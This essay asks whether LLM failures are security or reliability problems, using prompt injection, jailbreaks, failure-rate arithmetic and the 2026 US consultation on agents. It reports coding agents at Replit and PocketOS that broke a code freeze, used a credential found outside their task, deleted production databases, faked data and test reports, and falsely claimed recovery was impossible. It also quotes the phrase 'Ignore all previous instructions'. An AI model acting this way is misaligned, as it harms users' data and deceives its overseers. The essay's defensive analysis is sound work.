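# Is LLM safety a security problem or a reliability problem?

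## What it means to call unreliable behaviour a security or a reliability problem

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing a probability for each possible next word, picking one, and repeating the process. Companies train these models on enormous amounts of human writing and build them into chat assistants, coding tools and agents. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as sending mail or changing files. All of these products sometimes do what they should not. Some people who work on them call this a security problem, because somebody may cause the failure on purpose, while others call it a problem of reliability and effectiveness, because the product fails at its job even when nobody is attacking it. The choice affects whether a team with a limited budget starts by hunting for attacks or by measuring how often the product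 works.

Suppose an assistant sends a file to the wrong person. Its user asks it to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and mentions that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The assistant opens the notes, extracts a document name and an address, fetches the file and emails it. The user's request comes from a Google DeepMind paper that the programmer Simon Willison discusses in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025).

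The model may pick the wrong address by accident, because the notes mention two Bobs or include an address that Bob gave up last year. Someone with access to the notes may also cause the error deliberately, by adding an instruction for any assistant that reads them to use a different address for Bob, which the model then follows. In both cases, the user makes an ordinary request and gets an ordinary confirmation, but the confidential file goes to a stranger.

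People use overlapping terms for such events. Reliability is how dependably a system does its task across repeated runs and ordinary variation, when no one is trying to make it fail. An assistant that picks the right Bob on Monday and the wrong one on Tuesday, from the same notes, has a reliability problem. Researchers at Princeton have proposed measuring reliability separately from average accuracy. Effectiveness is how well a system does the job its owner deployed it for. Unreliable behaviour lowers effectiveness, but so does a mistake the system makes every time.

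Safety is the avoidance of harm, whatever its cause. Security is the protection of confidentiality, integrity and availability, usually against an adversary. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the data, integrity means that nobody tampers with the data or the system, and availability means that the system works when an authorised user needs it. An adversary is a person or system that chooses inputs to cause a failure. The word "usually" matters because Bob's document loses its confidentiality in both versions of the story, but only one version involves an adversary.

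Two kinds of attack come up constantly. The first, prompt injection, hides instructions in material the model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. Willison named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. He says prompt injection works because developers join the user's trusted request and the untrusted text of an email or web page into a single stream, and there is no known reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one part of the stream while treating the rest only as data. In an interview with RedMonk, a software analyst firm, he said the weakness is in the applications developers build on top of models rather than in the models themselves. Examples include the planted line in the meeting notes and EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft Copilot.

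Jailbreaking is different because the user is the adversary. The user writes an input that gets around the restrictions the developer trained into the model, for instance to obtain instructions it would normally refuse to give. Attacks on a model's instructions can take very little effort. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) reports that the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions" overrode the developer's standing instructions on OpenAI's leading models for 22 months, from September 2022 to July 2024.

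### Average failure rate and worst-case failure

The two camps also count differently. Write p(x) for the share of ordinary uses in which the input is x, and f(x) for the probability that the system fails on that input. The average failure rate, the share of ordinary uses in which the system fails, is then

average failure rate = Σ p(x) · f(x),

with the sum running over all inputs. The worst-case failure is the most harmful behaviour that any permitted input can bring about. If H(x) stands for the worst harm that input x can lead to, this is

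worst case = max H(x),

with the maximum running over the same inputs. The term p(x) has dropped out. An input that no ordinary user would type in a century counts for nothing in the average and may decide the worst case entirely.

Suppose the assistant sends files to the wrong person in 0.1% of ordinary uses. Over 10,000 uses its owner should expect about 10 misdirected files. Now suppose an attacker can make 1,000 independent tries, each with the same 0.1% chance. The chance that all of them fail is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 37%, so the attacker succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.999^1000, about 63%. The same formula gives the chance of at least one success for other rates and other amounts of patience:

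| Failure rate per try | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |

Along the diagonal, a tenfold reduction in the failure rate means the attacker needs ten times as many tries. This helps a lot if each try is expensive or risks detection, but very little if a script can make the tries overnight.

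A thousand honest users also have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure between them, so the probability alone does not distinguish an attacker from a crowd of ordinary users. The difference is that the attacker wants the failure and can use the one attempt that works while ignoring the 999 that don't. A file sent to the wrong place by chance will often reach a colleague who deletes it, whereas the attacker's copy goes to the person who most wants to misuse it. Real attempts are also not independent, because a defender who notices the first fifty can block the account, and an attacker who studies them can improve the next one.

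The 0.1% failure rate could also describe two very different machines. One fails on every input with probability 0.1%, while the other works perfectly on 999 inputs in every thousand and always fails on the remaining one. Their average failure rates are identical, but an attacker who has found the bad input needs only one try against the second machine. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) make this point in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, with the example of a route to failure that is triggered by accident once in a million times, but that an attacker who controls it can trigger every time.

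Qi and colleagues also express the contrast as two mathematical problems. Developers who want fewer accidents minimise the expected loss over a fixed distribution of inputs. Those who face an attacker play a minimax game, in which they choose the system that minimises the largest loss the attacker can then cause by choosing the input. Much of what companies call safety training addresses the first problem. A company collects a large set of requests that the model ought to refuse and adjusts the model until it is unlikely to comply with them. The resulting low rate of compliance holds for requests like those in the set, but an attacker will start by writing a request unlike them.

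Estimating the average failure rate is a familiar task. If a team draws test cases at random from real use and sees no failure in about 3,000 of them, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%. The hard part is getting test cases that reflect real use. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) warns that some malfunctions appear only in realistic settings, so even an informative test of the model may not support firm claims about the product. Rare failures are also easy to miss. A failure with a probability of one in a million will almost certainly not show up in 3,000 tests, but a product with ten million uses a day will produce about ten of them daily, even without an attacker. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, a 2026 conference paper, starts from the concern that events nobody observed during development become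 prominent once millions of people use the system.

Security researcher Thomas Dullien wants a firmer measure of safety than a test score. In *A non-anthropomorphized view of LLMs* (2025), a post on his blog ADD / XOR / ROL, he treats a language model as a function that generates sequences of words, and says that alignment and safety should mean being able to quantify and bound the probability of undesirable sequences. This is a narrower use of "safety" than the avoidance of harm. The probability of any given sequence is easy to calculate by multiplying together the probabilities of each word given the words before it. If someone could add up these probabilities for all undesirable sequences, the developer could promise at most one bad output in every N runs. Nobody can do this, because it requires specifying which sequences to include, and nobody knows how to describe "undesirable" except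 by example.

Bob's address is an awkward case because the string itself is harmless and becomes undesirable only when combined with a particular file and a particular user's intention.

Dullien considers the worst case as well as the average. He adds that for any undesirable output short enough to fit in the model's window of text, one can pick the preceding text that makes this output most probable. This leaves open how probable the output can become. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023) partly answer that question by proving, within their own theoretical framework, that for any behaviour the model exhibits with some finite probability there are prompts that trigger it, and that longer prompts can trigger it with higher probability. If their assumptions hold for real products, training that makes a bad behaviour rarer without eliminating it still leaves prompts that trigger it. A defender would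 most like to know how long an attacker would need to find such a prompt and whether the product accepts prompts of the required length, but the theorem doesn't address either question.

### Sorting failures by intent

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) proposes distinguishing the two by whether anyone intended the harm. It defines AI safety as avoiding unintended harmful outcomes despite uncertainty about inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use, and AI security as resilience against intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. A chatbot that gives false medical advice because of gaps in its training data has a safety problem, while one that produces disinformation because an attacker used prompt injection has a security problem. Here too, "safety" is narrower than avoiding harm whatever its cause, because it excludes harm from intentional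 attacks.

They explain the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may garble the message, so Alice sends a checksum with it, a short number computed from the message by a public formula. Bob applies the formula to the message he receives. If his number differs from Alice's, something was corrupted on the way. The checksum is useless against an intelligent opponent. Eve can intercept the message, change it, compute the checksum of her version with the same formula, and forward both, so Bob's check passes.

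The remedy is a message authentication code, which Alice computes from the message and a secret key that only she and Bob share. Eve can still change the message, but without the key she cannot compute the code for the new text.

The comparison is a good one, but Lin and colleagues do not dwell on the fact that the authentication code also catches noise, because a message garbled by accident fails the check just as a forged one does. The checksum catches only noise, so the security tool covers most of the reliability problem but the reverse does not hold. Alice would still want an error-correcting code to repair damaged messages rather than just reject them. Each defence for language models has to be examined separately to see whether the same relationship holds.

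A defect that both chance and an attacker can trigger can be either a safety or a security problem. Williams-King and colleagues give an example in the programming language C. A program has an array of 100 numbers, in positions 0 to 99, and a separate variable with the value 5. One line mistakenly writes a 7 to position 100, which does not exist. C does not check for this, so the 7 overwrites the 5 in the neighbouring variable. Nobody intended this and the program now computes with a wrong number, so by the definition from intent it is a safety problem, but it is a security problem when an attacker exploits the line. Attackers can use errors of this kind to read and write a computer's memory at will, and often to take over the machine. Memory-handling errors make up about 70% of the vulnerabilities reported each year, by the counts that Williams-King and colleagues cite.

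The line of code has not changed. We can classify events by intent, but not a defect that has yet to cause one. Lin and colleagues accept that the categories interact, for example when attackers exploit safety flaws. So their definition is more useful for writing up an incident than for deciding what to repair first. Whether an accident or an attack triggers the defect, the repair is to check the position before writing or to use a language that does so automatically. The assistant with the meeting notes has a similar defect, because it will mail a confidential file to any address it extracts, whether the address is out of date or planted.

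Intent can also be hard to establish even after the event. Qi and colleagues concede a grey area where casual users feed a system hostile inputs out of curiosity or for fun, and mention Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, as a failure of that sort. In 2026, Willison drew attention to an OpenAI report on models in training that had to summarise their own earlier work when they ran out of space. Some of the text they wrote in those summaries acted as an injected instruction when they read it back. Willison calls this prompt injection, and the mechanism fits, but there was no outside attacker and it is hard to say whose intent would count.

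The label can also affect a company's legal liability. Qi and colleagues consider how an American court might treat two companies. The first installed no safeguards, and its model failed and caused people tangible harm. With caveats, that company could be liable. The second followed best practice, but users broke through its safeguards in order to do harm, which may sever the causal link to the company. This area of law is murky, as they say, but a vendor that can describe a failure as an attack may have a better defence than one that must describe it as a malfunction. Vendors' own classifications therefore call for some care.

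### Why each camp thinks its problem comes first

Developers often respond to prompt injection by training another model to recognise it, and report that the detector catches 99% of attacks. Willison, who argues the security side, answers that in application security "99% is a failing grade", because an adversary's job is to find the remaining 1%. He says the same in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* about products that advertise 95%. If a detector misses 5% of attacks, 20 independent attempts have a 64% chance of getting at least one through, and an attacker can easily send 20 emails. At a 1% miss rate, it takes about 100 attempts to reach the same chance.

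The percentages overstate how well the detector works, because they come from a collection of known attacks and an adversary can write new ones. Willison wants protection that does not depend on probability, similar to how programmers protect against SQL injection by keeping commands and data separate.

A 99% success rate is inadequate against attackers, but it can be good enough for other purposes. A spelling corrector that is right 99% of the time is a fine product. A detector that catches 99% of accidental mix-ups in outgoing mail would prevent nearly all of the accidental harm, since stale address lists do not adapt to evade it. Qi and colleagues object when people cite successful jailbreaks as proof that safety training is worthless, because the training does reduce accidental harm even though it fails to stop a determined opponent. They want separate scores for accidental harm and deliberate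 attacks.

Those who see unreliable behaviour as a reliability problem object that talk of attackers assumes the product works. Raji, Kumar and colleagues call this the functionality assumption in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022). They note that ethical guidelines for AI focus mainly on malicious people misusing supposedly functional products, and that few consider whether the product does what its vendor claims. Their counterexamples include two failures that involved no attacker. Michigan's MIDAS algorithm falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment fraud, and one of the people accused had to file for bankruptcy before the state cleared him two years later. A language model in Google's search engine answered a question about what to do during a seizure with advice on what not to do.

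Raji and colleagues selected 283 incidents from a database of more than 800, all from 2012 to 2021 and all cases where a failure of the technology had caused harm, and sorted them by cause. Some systems attempted the impossible, such as reading criminality from a face. In other cases the engineering was bad, conditions changed after deployment, or the vendor overstated what the product could do. The taxonomy lists failure under adversarial attack next to ordinary lack of robustness, among the failures that appear after deployment, so security is classified as one part of whether a system works. Raji and colleagues add that some research on adversarial inputs lacks a believable account of what real adversaries are likely to do.

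The incidents in the paper predate today's general-purpose assistants, and most concern systems that classify or score people. The paper also dismisses loss of control over autonomous systems as an extremely premature concern, a judgement made before companies gave language models access to mailboxes and servers. But its central argument, that one should ask whether to deploy a product that fails at its ordinary task before asking how to defend it, depends on neither the incidents nor that judgement. The argument is limited, however, because a product can pass every test of ordinary function and still hand over the contents of a mailbox to anyone who words the request the right way.

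Reliability is not enough for safety either, even when there is no attacker. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies accidents, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. In one of her examples, the Mars Polar Lander, the spacecraft's legs produced a spurious signal as they unfolded during descent, which was normal and expected. The software treated the signal as a touchdown, as its specification required, and shut off the engines before the craft had landed. Every part worked as designed, and the accident came from how the parts interacted.

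An assistant can be consistent and still unsafe. If it always uses the address in the notes, as its developer specified, but nobody at the company updates the notes, it can send messages to the wrong address while behaving identically on every run and passing a consistency test. Conversely, an assistant that breaks down half the time before sending anything is unreliable but quite safe from leaks. Leveson's point is therefore an argument against trying to achieve safety only by lowering the model's failure rate, but it doesn't support looking only for attackers either.

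Qi and colleagues conclude that risk management needs both perspectives and should name each explicitly, because a perspective that isn't named tends to be neglected. They searched the technical report on Meta's Llama 2 model and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, with none of those five in a passage about attacks on the model. The US Food and Drug Administration already had safety rules for medical devices, but in 2014 it had to issue separate guidance to make manufacturers consider cybersecurity. The choice of term also affects research funding. A National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems excluded work on adversaries, which a defence research programme funded instead.

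In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, objected that this excluded bias, which can cause harm without an attacker.

Security and reliability can compete, so developers can't always pursue both fully. Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks against it, can improve behaviour in the worst case while lowering accuracy on ordinary inputs, and Qi and colleagues say it may not be possible to optimise both at once. Developers also have limited time and staff, so they have to decide which problem to work on first.

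With Bob's document, a reliability team would start by replaying a few thousand ordinary requests, counting the wrong recipients, and improving how the assistant looks up addresses. It could get the error rate down to 0.1% or lower without ever testing notes that somebody had tampered with. A security team would start by assuming that an attacker has tampered with the notes. It would apply least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the access its task needs, and let the assistant send files only to addresses the user has approved. That blocks the planted address, and also the stale one if the user has removed it from the list, but it doesn't stop the assistant from sending the wrong document to Bob's approved address.

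## Coding agents that deleted production data without an attacker

Least privilege is a security rule, but it also limits the damage when a system makes a mistake. Two companies learned this when coding agents, which write and run software for their users, deleted their production databases with no attacker involved. A production database holds the live data that a business and its customers rely on, rather than the copies that programmers use for tests.

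### Replit, July 2025

Replit is an online platform where people describe an application in ordinary words and an agent builds it, a practice its users call vibe coding. Jason Lemkin, who founded the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, spent about nine days in July 2025 building an app there and posted about it as he went. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to the technology news site The Stack.

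Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the system. His instructions included "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission" (Tom's Hardware, *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*), and he had told the agent always to show him proposed changes before making them (SFist, 2025). According to his company's account, published by SaaStr, he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters not to change code during the freeze. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) links the same number to another offence, apparently the agent's creation of a database of 4,000 fictional people. Whatever the exact count, he had clearly forbidden the changes.

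During the freeze, the agent ran database queries that came back empty, then ran destructive commands on the live database, deleting records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. When Lemkin asked, the agent confirmed the deletion, wrote that it had "panicked", and rated the severity of its actions at 95 out of 100. These statements are poor evidence about the cause, because a language model that has to explain a disaster produces a plausible explanation, and people often mention panic when they explain their own disasters.

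The agent also told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database, so a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, was impossible. This claim could have done more harm than the deletion, but Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and it worked. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already listed database changes as something a rollback reverses, but SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on the subject. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he should have challenged the claim.

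The Stack is sceptical of the whole affair. "Production" overstates the status of a project Lemkin had put together in days, and he never published his full prompts, so outsiders cannot establish why the model chose those commands. The commands worked because Replit used a single database for testing and live data, and the agent could write to it. SaaStr admits it never imagined that testing and live data would share a database.

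Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable in a 20 July post, which NDTV reproduces. He said the company had begun to separate development databases from production ones automatically, and promised a refund, a postmortem and a mode in which the agent could only discuss plans. Replit also gave the agent access to the company's recovery documentation, according to SaaStr. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the production database and reads it through a read-only copy. Replit's *Data recovery* page describes how users can restore a production database to an earlier point in time.

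The code freeze proved harder to fix. On the day of Masad's post, Lemkin tried another freeze and the agent broke it within seconds. SaaStr welcomed the planning mode but doubted that it would enforce a freeze, because once a user leaves that mode to do any work, the freeze again depends only on instructions to the agent.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, and its hosting company, Railway, both published accounts of the deletion of PocketOS's production data, which Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates to 24 April 2026. They agree on the main sequence of events but disagree about some of the causes.

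Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that PocketOS was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a rehearsal copy of the system, when it hit a mismatch in login credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the disk that holds a database. This required an API token, a string of characters that shows Railway, the company hosting the volume, that a request comes from an authorised customer. The agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed its user to delete volumes. A single request to Railway took nine seconds to delete the production database and the backups stored in the same volume.

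The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from PocketOS's customers, who had no records of them. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old, so he and his customers rebuilt bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

The customer eventually got all its data back, according to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway. The deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable, he writes, but Railway also keeps disaster backups offsite. Railway already kept volumes for 48 hours after they were deleted through its web dashboard, but deletions through the API took effect at once. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, extends the 48-hour delay to the API.

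Railway's staff knew that the grace period for deletions applied only to the dashboard. In a support thread titled *Postgress volume lost*, an employee explained this to a customer who had lost a volume on 13 April, and said that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. The PocketOS agent made the same API call eleven days later.

Crane stresses that he was paying for the most capable model available and had explicit safety rules in place. A newer model may have the same problem. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") (Antipov, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and that backups saved only part of the data. This is a single second-hand report, so we can't infer from it how often such errors happen.

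### Why a prompt is a request and an access right is a limit

The model receives an instruction such as "make no changes" as text, along with the rest of the conversation, the code and any error messages. A good instruction makes a deletion command much less likely but doesn't rule one out, and some later combination of text may make it likely again.

The database server enforces access rights outside the model. When the agent sends a deletion command, the server checks the permissions attached to the agent's credentials. If they don't include deletion, the server returns an error and deletes nothing. It does this whether the model misunderstood its task, ignored an instruction or followed one that an attacker had planted.

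Written rules also have gaps in their wording. The PocketOS agent, asked to explain itself, quoted a rule against running destructive "git commands" unless the user requests them. Git is a program that keeps track of versions of code, and deleting a disk through Railway's API is not a git command. Any human colleague would have understood the intention behind the rule, and the agent's own explanation treated the deletion as a violation. But a rule that depends on the reader to extend it to new cases is a weak barrier in front of a production database. As Crane puts it, "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing." (A system prompt is the standing set of instructions that a developer gives a model.)

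Security specialists at Amazon's cloud division and the SANS Institute, a training organisation, reach the same conclusion in guidance described in Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*. They recommend a default-deny rule for tool calls, which means that software outside the model refuses every action the company has not expressly allowed. Help Net Security notes that this check works even when the model is misbehaving or its prompt is poisoned, so it covers both accidents and attacks, as Alice's authentication code does. CaMeL and other designs against prompt injection also put controls outside the model.

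### The limits that would have stopped the loss

Separate test and production systems would have prevented the Replit deletion, because the agent's commands would have hit test data. PocketOS had a separate staging environment but still lost its production data, because one token worked in both environments. Separation therefore has to cover credentials as well as databases, since an agent can use any key it finds on the machine, whether or not its owner meant to give it access.

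Least privilege addresses this directly, but Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Railway's tokens allowed it. Crane says that every token had full powers and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, including ones limited to a single project or environment, but admits that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious. Both could be partly right. A token limited to staging would have prevented this deletion. But PocketOS needed its token to manage domains, and if those domains belonged to live services, the token had to work in production. Letting a production token change domains but not delete disks requires limits on individual operations, which Crane asks for. Abdelwahab mentions fine-grained permissions only for third-party apps that act on a user's behalf.

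Software that enforced human approval for irreversible actions would have stopped both deletions. Lemkin had asked to see every change in advance, but the agent could still make changes without showing him. Crane wants a confirmation that the agent can't complete by itself, such as one sent to a person's phone. Railway's documentation now describes a file-deletion command that blocks AI agents and requires a human to run it. But a check on one command doesn't cover other ways to delete data, and the PocketOS agent had bypassed Railway's ordinary tools by calling the API directly.

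People also make mistakes when approving changes. In Replit's current system, the agent's changes to the structure of the test database reach production when the user approves them and publishes the app. According to the documentation, if someone renames a table and doesn't confirm the rename at that point, the data in it is lost. Replit flags changes that could remove data and lets the user try the app on a migrated copy first, which helps a careful user more than a hurried one. A delay before deletion takes effect requires less care, because users can still undo a mistake they didn't foresee.

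Backups are useful only if the agent can't delete them too. PocketOS's backups were in the same volume as the data, so one command destroyed both. SANS and Amazon recommend backups that nobody can alter, in storage that the agent's credentials can't reach. Even with such backups, the company loses time, and a recovery that takes days does little for a customer waiting at a rental desk on Saturday morning. Somebody also has to know that the backup exists and have practised restoring it, because the agent may give wrong advice about it.

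### An illustrative calculation of error rate against access

The numbers here are invented. Suppose a company's agents take 200,000 actions a month, and one action in 100,000 is an error that deletes live data. Write N for the number of actions, p for the probability that an action is such an error, and a for the share of these errors that the company's systems allow to go through. Then

expected losses per month = N · p · a.

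If the agents have full access, a is 1 and the company should expect 200,000 × 1/100,000 = 2 losses a month. Improving the agent lowers p. Removing its right to delete sets a to zero for this route, so p no longer matters. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one loss in a year is about 1 − e^(−12·N·p·a), which gives these results:

| Change | Expected losses per month | Average time between losses | Chance of a loss within a year |
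|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | about two weeks | over 99.9% |
| Error rate 10 times lower | 0.2 | 5 months | 91% |
| Error rate 100 times lower | 0.02 | 50 months | 21% |
| No right to delete | 0 by this route | none by this route | 0% by this route |

Even with an agent ten times as reliable, this company would probably still lose its database within the year. If the company used the agent ten times as much because it was more reliable, the expected number of losses would return to two a month. Backups aren't in the formula because they limit the damage from each loss without changing the number of losses.

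The zero in the last row depends on the company having set up its permissions correctly. Crane wrongly believed that the token could only manage domains. But permissions are much easier to check than error rates. By the rule of thumb from the first section, a team needs about three million test actions with no destructive errors to be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in a million. To find out whether a token can delete a volume, the team can create an empty volume and try to delete it with that token. It has to repeat this for every token the agent might find, which is tedious but feasible.

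An agent that can't delete records can still do the same damage if it can overwrite them with blanks. This is a good reason for Replit to withhold all write access to production.

### What limits leave undone

Engineers who put reliability first can reply that none of this makes the agent better at its job. If Railway had refused the deletion, PocketOS would have kept its data, but the credential mismatch in staging would have remained. The agent might then have asked for help or tried something else; Abdelwahab writes that agents which make a mistake tend to keep going. Limits also remove useful abilities, since an agent that can't touch production can't repair a live service overnight, even if a company bought it for that purpose.

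Much of the harm in the Replit case also came from actions the agent was permitted to take. Lemkin complained that it covered up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and that it misreported the results of a unit test, a check that one piece of code does what it should. A coding agent has to be able to write data and report on tests, so no access rule would have blocked this or the false claim about the rollback. A September 2026 SC Media UK headline, *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, describes another possible example. A junction is a link that makes one folder appear inside another, so an agent with permission to clear out a folder can end up deleting files stored elsewhere.

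There is also evidence that reliability needs separate attention. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) list the Replit deletion among their examples of unreliable agents. They tested 14 models on two benchmarks and found that over 18 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily while reliability improved only modestly. The models predate March 2026, so the gap may have changed since. Their measures cover whether an agent behaves the same way on repeated runs, copes with variations such as a rephrased request or a failed tool, and can tell when it is likely to be wrong. An agent that fails only on tasks its users can identify in advance is much easier to work with than one that fails unpredictably at the same rate, because people can do those tasks themselves.

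The paper also gives reliability engineers a reason to limit what agents can do. It measures how severe failures are separately from how often they happen, and calls this dimension safety in a narrow sense. It notes that industries such as aviation and nuclear power make the same distinction and may reject a part that fails rarely but catastrophically. By that standard, an agent with write access to the only copy of a live database needs restrictions even if it rarely makes errors. The paper's tests don't cover attackers, however, so a good score would not show that an agent can resist one.

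At Replit, a reliability team would probably have started by repeating long sessions under a code freeze and counting how often the agent broke it. It would also have given the agent the documentation on rollbacks. That could have reduced both the violations and the false advice, but an agent that broke the freeze only once in a thousand times would still have had write access to live data when it did. A security team would have started with the agent's credentials and found the shared database on the first day. It could then have stopped there, leaving the agent to keep inventing people and test results. The security team's first step is clearly better for preventing these two deletions, because it takes little work and its effect doesn't depend on how the model behaves, but it does nothing about the fake reports.

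### Whether "security incident" is a fair name

SaaStr describes Replit's changes as a "security overhaul", while Rabanser and colleagues classify the same deletion as a reliability failure. Both deletions are security failures if any loss of availability counts as one, but neither is under Lin and colleagues' definition, which requires someone with hostile intent. The US government consulted on this question in 2026.

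"Authorised" has two meanings, so calling the agents authorised doesn't settle the matter. The systems authorised both deletions in the technical sense. Railway's API, for example, received a valid token and carried out the request. Neither owner had authorised the deletions in the ordinary sense, and Lemkin had expressly forbidden changes. Company rules on access usually concern what the owner permits, so an employee who deletes records against orders breaks those rules even if his password works.

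"Security incident" is therefore a fair name for both deletions, as long as the report states that there was no attacker. Otherwise, readers will look for an intruder, and the vendor may avoid questions about why its product ignored its user. The name fits the PocketOS deletion better than the Replit one. Replit's agent misused access the platform had given it for its work. The PocketOS agent searched for a credential that nobody had given it for the task and used it on a system outside its assignment. A company's security staff would investigate an employee who did that, even if he was only trying to fix a login error.

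## The 2026 US consultation on whether errors without an attacker count as security

On 8 January 2026 the US government asked the public how to secure AI agents, and its list of risks could include accidents like the Replit and PocketOS deletions. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical guidelines. Responses were due by 9 March. The request covered only agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves, and excluded ordinary chatbots and the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks.

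The request also sets aside weaknesses that agents share with other software, such as faulty login checks. It divides the risks that come from the model itself into three classes:

- adversarial attacks, such as prompt injection or data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in the data a model learns from;
- backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that somebody deliberately built into a model;
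- uncompromised models, which no one has attacked, poisoned or fitted with a backdoor, but whose behaviour still threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability.

The wording on uncompromised models is broad enough to cover ordinary errors, but the examples are narrower. One is specification gaming, in which a model meets the literal terms of a goal in a way its owner didn't want, such as a coding agent deleting failing tests so that all the remaining ones pass. The other is the pursuit of misaligned objectives. Neither covers an agent that confuses two customers called Bob. No question in the request directly addresses whether ordinary errors are a security matter, so respondents could read it as including or excluding them.

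The consultation received more than 80 substantive comments, according to *Securing AI Agent Systems*, an overview by Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) for the Technology Policy Institute. The comments focused mostly on attackers, and the overview describes indirect prompt injection as the consensus top threat.

### The Princeton answer

Five researchers at Princeton expected this and wrote about uncompromised models instead. Their *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) has a section headed "Unreliable behavior is a security vulnerability, even absent adversaries". NIST had warned that security problems may undermine reliability. The researchers argue the reverse, that poor reliability undermines security. They say an agent needs no misaligned objective to be a threat, because behaving differently each time it runs is enough.

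They give the example of an airline's customer service agent that approves three of five identical refund requests and denies the other two. They call this a vulnerability because the agent enforces a policy inconsistently, and add that it exposes the airline to legal claims. Something similar happened in 2024, when ten journalists asked New York City's official chatbot the same question and got different, incorrect answers.

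The evidence comes from the study by Rabanser and colleagues, which has two versions. The filing relies on the February 2026 preprint, which covers 14 models released between early 2024 and late 2025. The version in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) covers 15 models and extends to mid-2026, with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 among the newest. Companies have released stronger models since, but the ICML version shows whether the gap between accuracy and reliability closed during the first half of 2026. The methods and results below are from that version unless otherwise stated.

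The researchers ran agents on two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. They used 165 tasks from GAIA that require web browsing, file handling and reasoning in several steps. The other benchmark, τ-bench, simulates customer service, where the agent can change bookings and issue refunds. Earlier work had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the researchers used the other 26. Each agent attempted each task five times under the same conditions. For models with an adjustable temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks words, the researchers set it to zero. Results can still differ between runs at that setting because a busy server may group and round its calculations differently each time.

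They divide reliability into four dimensions. One of them, consistency, is whether an agent gets the same result on repeated runs, takes similar steps, and uses similar amounts of time and money.

Robustness measures how well the agent copes with disturbances. The researchers reworded each task five ways without changing its meaning, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the names and formats of data. The score is accuracy under disturbance divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 60% when users rephrase their requests scores 0.75.

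Predictability concerns whether an agent knows when it is likely to be wrong. After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it claims 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it is more confident on tasks it gets right than on tasks it gets wrong. An agent that claims 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its owner can't use that confidence to decide which results to check.

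Safety, in the narrow sense used in the study, depends on how often an agent breaks a rule and how bad the consequences are. Another language model reads the record of each task and looks for violations, such as a refund of the wrong amount or a skipped identity check. It rates them 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for severity. The score is

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations).

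Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare catastrophe. The safety score has the same weakness. An agent that commits a violation of the highest severity on 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a trivial violation on 4%. A bank would want to see the frequency and severity of violations separately.

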